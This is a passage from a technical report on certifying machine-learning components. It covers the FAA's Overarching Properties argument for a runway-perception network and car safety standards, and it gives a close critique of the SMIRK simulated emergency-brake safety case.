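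The premises for correctness concern the training process, the test data and the results. One group of engineers develops the network, and a logically separate activity tests it on data the developers have not seen. The testers check the trained network first and then the version on the aircraft's computer. The test data must represent the foreseeable conditions, but Paul and colleagues leave open how to test for that efficiently when conditions are complex. A more basic problem with the example is that none of the requirements limits the error, so nobody can say whether the night-time results are good enough.

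The properties apply only to the network and its filter, and engineers can certify the rest of the aircraft under the existing standards. This is a form of modular verification, with assumptions about the images that enter the unit and requirements on the system that receives its estimates. One assumption is that the aircraft prepares images exactly as the developers and testers did. Otherwise, the test results might not apply in flight.

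### The innocuity argument in full

Nobody can point to the parts of a network that no requirement calls for, so Paul and colleagues argue for innocuity by contradiction. Their claim is that any part of the component that its requirements do not call for has no unacceptable impact. It has two premises:

- **C1:** The component's safety assessment identifies every failure condition, meaning any behaviour that could contribute to an unacceptable impact.
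- **C2:** Requirements on the component, or on the system that receives its output, mitigate every failure condition in the assessment.

Written out step by step, the reasoning is:

1. Suppose some unrequested part of the network had an unacceptable impact.
2. The behaviour that caused the impact would be a failure condition, by definition.
3. The safety assessment would have identified it (C1).
4. At least one requirement would mitigate it (C2).
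5. The component meets its requirements, as the correctness argument shows, and engineers have separately verified the receiving system. The impact therefore could not happen, which contradicts the first step.

*Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier version, which it calls an "ad-hoc solution" for lack of a way to identify a network's parts. In that version, only requirements on the component itself could mitigate a failure. The runway system required a change because a perception unit cannot detect that its estimate for an ordinary image is wrong, so something outside the unit has to detect the error.

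The logic is valid and doesn't depend on what any part of the network is for, but the premises are hard to satisfy together. If engineers list specific failure conditions, such as errors caused by tilted images, they can design a remedy for each but may miss others. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove that an assessment has identified every failure condition of such a system in the real world. Engineers could instead list a single condition, "the estimate is wrong", which would include every error. C1 would then be easy to meet for wrong estimates, but C2 would require a safeguard that works against all of them.

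### What the evidence would have to show

Paul and colleagues do not prescribe how to demonstrate any premise, but the 2023 report suggests what evidence to use for a simpler system at level D. That system supplies backup power to a flight recorder and uses two networks to monitor its battery. For C1, a reviewer would confirm that the safety assessment had identified every failure mode, and for C2, that the requirements mitigated them. A careful reading may be enough at level D, but at level A, a reviewer's opinion that nothing is missing would be weak support for a claim about an aircraft with no pilot to intervene.

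The remedies in the runway system also leave gaps. The requirement on training data does not control how the network behaves after training. The input filter needs a definition of an abnormal image, which Paul and colleagues list as an open question. The comparison of the three units is therefore the main protection against a wrong estimate for an ordinary image.

This comparison has the same weakness as the pair of sign-reading networks. If two units make the same mistake, they agree, and no warning is required. The three networks are also not required to differ.

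The ten-cycle delay could be a problem too. An aircraft rolling at 30 metres per second and pointing 3 degrees off the centreline drifts about 1.6 metres sideways per second. If the system processes ten images a second, the warning comes after 1.6 metres of drift. At one image a second, the rate at which the training images were collected, it comes after 16 metres. In the version without a pilot, the warning is also useless unless another system responds to it. Paul and colleagues describe the use of three units as a simple example of a remedy. They don't know how to calculate a failure probability for a network as engineers do for a sensor, so nobody can compare the design with the maximum probability allowed for catastrophic failures.

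Some components allow good evidence for innocuity. *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (2025) applies the properties to three learned systems, including a collision-avoidance network that imitates a table, and finds that the strategies differ with the technology. For that network, a safety net like the one Christensen and colleagues built would come close to satisfying both premises if the table is correct. Engineers have no such table for runway images, so they would need an independent monitor or much stronger test results.

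An explanation of the network could help with C1 by suggesting failure conditions that nobody had thought of, such as a reliance on tyre marks. None of the premises requires such an explanation, though Paul and colleagues ask whether future arguments could include some explanation of the design.

### Judging arguments instead of checking objectives

The properties met resistance when the FAA presented them at a public workshop in 2016. *Overarching Properties*, a page by the engineering company Patmos, lists concerns about training, consistency, oversight, acceptance by other authorities and whether the approach would save money. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* describes the properties as too abstract to be a complete means of compliance, but suggests that a more specific set could be developed for machine learning.

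Daw and Holloway (2025), in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, reply that the properties are deliberately abstract so that they can apply to technologies the standards did not anticipate. They cite case studies of 14 systems and tools, five of which involve machine learning, but don't report that an authority has approved any of the five on this basis. For one of the five, the battery monitor, they say the developers established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness because of doubts about how representative the data was. This is puzzling because the 2023 argument derives innocuity partly from correctness. If the later study used the same reasoning, innocuity should also have remained unproven.

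Consistency is a more serious concern. Under DO-178C, the objectives are fixed and the applicant negotiates only how to meet them. Daw and Holloway accept that with the Overarching Properties, the two sides must also negotiate what the objectives should be. They consider this unavoidable for a technology on which experts have not reached a consensus. But one assessor might then accept a review as evidence for C1 while another demands a million test images. The working group tried to write criteria for judging whether a product has the properties, but gave up after case studies in 2018 exposed deficiencies. It turned to explicit arguments instead. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) is a guide to them. Holloway concedes that the usual ways of evaluating arguments take training and experience, and are not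 foolproof.

Critics of safety arguments in general also worry about bias. In 2011, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence. A recent example was the British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case should have exposed the danger, but that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway". An engineer preparing an innocuity argument may make the same mistake, believing the network is safe and stopping the search for failure conditions too soon.

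Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and more focused on risk. Daw and Holloway want reviewers to search for "defeaters", meaning gaps and counterarguments, and advise against automating the arguments before people understand what counts as sufficient reasoning. Searching for defeaters should help, but reviewers can spot a missing failure condition only if they think of it.

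Supporters can also fairly reply to anyone who demands proof only of the new method that the existing approach has never been proved sufficient. Graydon and Holloway note in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work.

An authority could limit its assessors' discretion by agreeing on minimum evidence in advance. Holloway suggests that first-time applicants propose an existing guidance document as their process for showing the three properties. Once ED-324 is published, the developer of a level C network could use its objectives this way and write a custom argument only for innocuity. At levels A and B, which ED-324 does not cover, the applicant would have to justify the evidence for all three properties.

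## Pedestrian detection under car safety standards

Car engineers are used to writing explicit safety arguments because ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, requires them. ISO 26262 derives from IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial equipment, and has many of the same software requirements as DO-178C. Two later documents, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, cover dangers that learned components create.

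### Integrity levels for cars

ISO 26262 assigns each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (the least demanding) to D. Engineers rate how severe the harm would be (1 to 3), how often the driving situation arises (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for the driver to avoid the harm (1 to 3). In the table of levels in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), the level depends on the sum of these scores. A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. The level is therefore lower when the driver can easily intervene.

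The level determines which kinds of test coverage the standard recommends. Branch coverage is close to aviation's decision coverage.

| Coverage | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Branch | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| MC/DC | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |

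*Assisted Coverage Closure* (2015) gives the recommendations for statement coverage. The software company Qt gives those for branch coverage, and *Multiple Analyses, Requirements Once* (2019) gives the recommendation for MC/DC at level D.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) proposes keeping this coverage requirement for learned components but measuring neuron coverage or the neuron version of MC/DC. If coverage is too low, developers would have to add tests or give a rationale. One stated purpose of the requirement is to show that there is "no unintended functionality". Neuron measures cannot show this, but developers could use the rationale to argue for it in another way.

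Engineers can also split a requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, each at a lower level. For example, two level B elements can together meet a level D requirement. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) explains that this helps when a complex element cannot meet the rigour required at a high level. A neural network is an obvious candidate for this approach, but two networks may make the same mistakes, as with the runway sign readers.

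### Harm without a fault

A neural network may fail to detect a pedestrian in unusual clothing even when its hardware is intact and its code has no errors. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so this kind of failure falls under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but is not capable enough. ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate attacks.

Under ISO 21448, engineers identify scenarios that could lead to harm, change the system where the risk is unacceptable, and test it in the known scenarios. They then search for unknown scenarios and estimate how likely the system is to encounter any they have missed. This addresses unintended behaviour more directly than measuring code coverage does, although nobody can be sure how many dangerous scenarios remain undiscovered.

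ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) considers a learned component that estimates a battery's charge, with ISO/PAS 8800 covering the AI system and its models and ISO 26262 covering the rest. Aviation draws a similar boundary around its ML constituent.

Requirements for the AI system come partly from outside that boundary. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. The paper says nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. Pai's derivation for the aircraft braking system is an example of this step.

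ISO/PAS 8800 covers machine learning in general, and ISO says it does not focus on the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks. The contents of the August 2024 ISO draft list several relevant topics in annexes marked "informative", which offer guidance but impose no requirements. One annex discusses how to identify software units within a neural network, which matters because ISO 26262 measures structural coverage by unit. Another includes heat maps and interpretable internal features among possible safety measures, which developers can use as evidence. The specification has been due for revision since February 2026.

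### An emergency brake open to inspection

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete safety case for a learned component, together with its code and data. SMIRK is an emergency brake that works only in a driving simulator. It is designed for a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 kilometres per hour, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. It works as follows:

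1. Radar detects an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds.
2. A network called YOLOv5s, with about 7.5 million parameters, looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the detected object resembles those in the training data.
4. Simple rules reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

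The second network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image into 1,024 numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. It learned to do this from the training images, so it should reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK rejects the detection if the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004.

Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This was promising for detecting nightfall or fog, but the background obscured the differences between pedestrians and other objects. They therefore gave it only the part of the image around the detected object, which probably made it worse at recognising when the car had left its intended conditions. The autoencoder also runs only after the detector has found a pedestrian, so it can prevent false alarms but can't catch pedestrians the detector missed.

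### Requirements for the learned part

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. The first is that SMIRK misses a pedestrian, who may die, although the driver can still brake. The second is ghost braking, in which SMIRK brakes for something that is not a pedestrian. This can also be fatal, and the driver can do nothing about it. Borg and colleagues did not assign integrity levels, but if both hazards received the highest scores for severity and frequency, a missed pedestrian would be at level B and ghost braking at level D.

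The requirements therefore set stricter limits on false detections than on misses. The next table compares four of them with the results on the verification data.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
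| Groups of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

(The first row understates the detector's performance, because Borg and colleagues divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. Counting only images that contain one, the final rate is 98%.)

The last result fails the requirement as written. Borg and colleagues counted it as a pass because their results table uses a limit of 3% instead of 1%.

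SMIRK's developers took the 93% limit from an example in a guidance document. They checked that it was workable for SMIRK but did not derive it from an acceptable rate of deaths or injuries. Meeting it is therefore weaker evidence of safety than meeting a target like Pai's, even if the tests are perfect.

### What the simulated data showed

The simulator produced 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with basic shapes, such as cubes and cones. The pedestrian scenarios used eight human figures and varied their speed, direction and position. Borg and colleagues used separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification, and each figure appeared in only one of them. Engineers who had not developed the network verified it.

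The 208,884 images in the verification set showed only three human figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. If errors depend mainly on a person's appearance, the set provides much less evidence than the same number of images of different people would.

The autoencoder reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23 and rejected every basic shape. Most of the remaining false detections were distant children whom the detector had found but outlined badly, so braking would have been correct.

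However, missed pedestrians rose from 210 to 2,972. The published counts show that all 2,762 additional misses were within 50 metres and that 2,546 of them were images of the construction worker. Because each pedestrian figure appeared in the same scenarios, those 2,546 misses are about 9% of the worker's images at that range, above the 7% limit. The combined result of 3.2% does not show this. Borg and colleagues looked more closely at children, whom they considered the most troublesome group, and found a miss rate of only 0.81% within 50 metres.

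A likely cause is that nobody in the development data wore work clothes. The autoencoder may have correctly flagged the worker as unfamiliar, but SMIRK does not brake for pedestrians flagged this way. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it also keeps rejecting it, so a single bad image, which Pai's aircraft system would tolerate, can prevent braking for the rest of the encounter.

Borg and colleagues then tested the whole system. They chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions, so that every pair of conditions was included. They added 13 scenarios with basic shapes and repeated all 38 with small random changes. SMIRK never braked for a shape. It braked in all 25 original pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23 of them.

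In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second. The car had about a second to brake, so a real car should have slowed much more. Borg and colleagues do not explain the difference. Both tests count as passes because the car was only required to start braking.

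### How the safety case fits together

The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each with an argument template that developers complete with their own evidence.

| Stage | What developers must argue | Main evidence for SMIRK |
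|---|---|---|
| Scope | The component meets the safety requirements that the system gives it | Hazard analysis and the arguments below |
| Requirements | Detailed requirements preserve the intent of the original ones | Formal review by several organisations |
| Data | The data is relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Data requirements, statistics and reviews |
| Learning | The type of model and its settings are suitable | Development records and internal tests |
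| Verification | The model meets its requirements on new data | Tests by separate engineers |
| Deployment | The requirements still hold in the complete system | Simulated driving and the autoencoder |

AMLAS specifies 34 documents, including test results and the datasets. They let a reviewer trace a claim to its evidence, and SMIRK's published records made it possible to find the problem with the construction worker. But as in aviation, the tracing does not extend into the network.

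### Boundary and insight

The argument assumes that the learned component's requirements are correct, which the safety case for the whole vehicle must justify. The component also depends on the radar to report objects in time and on the driver to take over when the component rejects a detection. Within this scope, the main evidence comes from testing the detector as a single unit.

This is close to modular verification, but the guarantee is statistical and engineers checked it on only a few human figures. The boundary also affects how reviewers should judge the autoencoder. The autoencoder clearly reduces false detections, but a review of the whole car would also have to consider what happens to the pedestrians it rejects.

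The safety case requires very little insight into how the detector works. SMIRK does not explain its outputs, and Borg and colleagues made the safety case easier to understand by choosing a simple measure of accuracy instead. They studied the autoencoder's errors and found that it could not reliably distinguish pedestrians from cylinders at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. They did not need to understand its internal features to do this.

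Hawkins and colleagues call interpretability a "soft constraint", which developers should include among the safety requirements only if it affects safety. They also say that neuron coverage is not strictly analogous to code coverage, though it can help find unusual inputs. But they ask developers to monitor a model's internal states during operation, as well as its inputs and outputs, whereas SMIRK's autoencoder examines only the input image.

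*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on assurance during development. The criticism is fair about AMLAS's emphasis, but its deployment stage does require monitoring of whether the original assumptions still hold.

### Why success in a simulator is limited

SMIRK's tests match its operating environment unusually well because it operates only in the simulator. Borg and colleagues say nobody should use it in a real vehicle.

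The simulated world contains only what programmers add to it, and the detector never had to distinguish a pedestrian from a deer, a cyclist or a road sign. Its success at rejecting cubes is therefore weak evidence about ghost braking on a real road. Every pedestrian also had the same radar signature, and all the basic shapes shared a simpler one. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. In earlier work, they found that very similar tests in two simulators could give considerably different results.

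They expect the requirements to carry over to real cars, but they expect the most change in the data and deployment evidence, which would have to show that the network can recognise real people.

### Railways and general industry

Railway and industrial standards use safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4. According to Qt, the European railway software standard EN 50128 recommends branch coverage at levels 1 and 2 and highly recommends it at levels 3 and 4. This raises the same problem for a neural network as the car standard does.

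IEC 61508 is stricter than ISO 26262 about combining independent elements. It lets a pair count as one level higher than its members, whereas ISO 26262 lets two ASIL B elements meet an ASIL D requirement, which is two levels higher.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for the first class. They are not sufficient for the second, but developers can find other methods to provide the necessary properties. No such methods are known for the third. SMIRK's detector would belong in the second class at best, because its developers had to replace code coverage with other evidence. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn this guidance into requirements.
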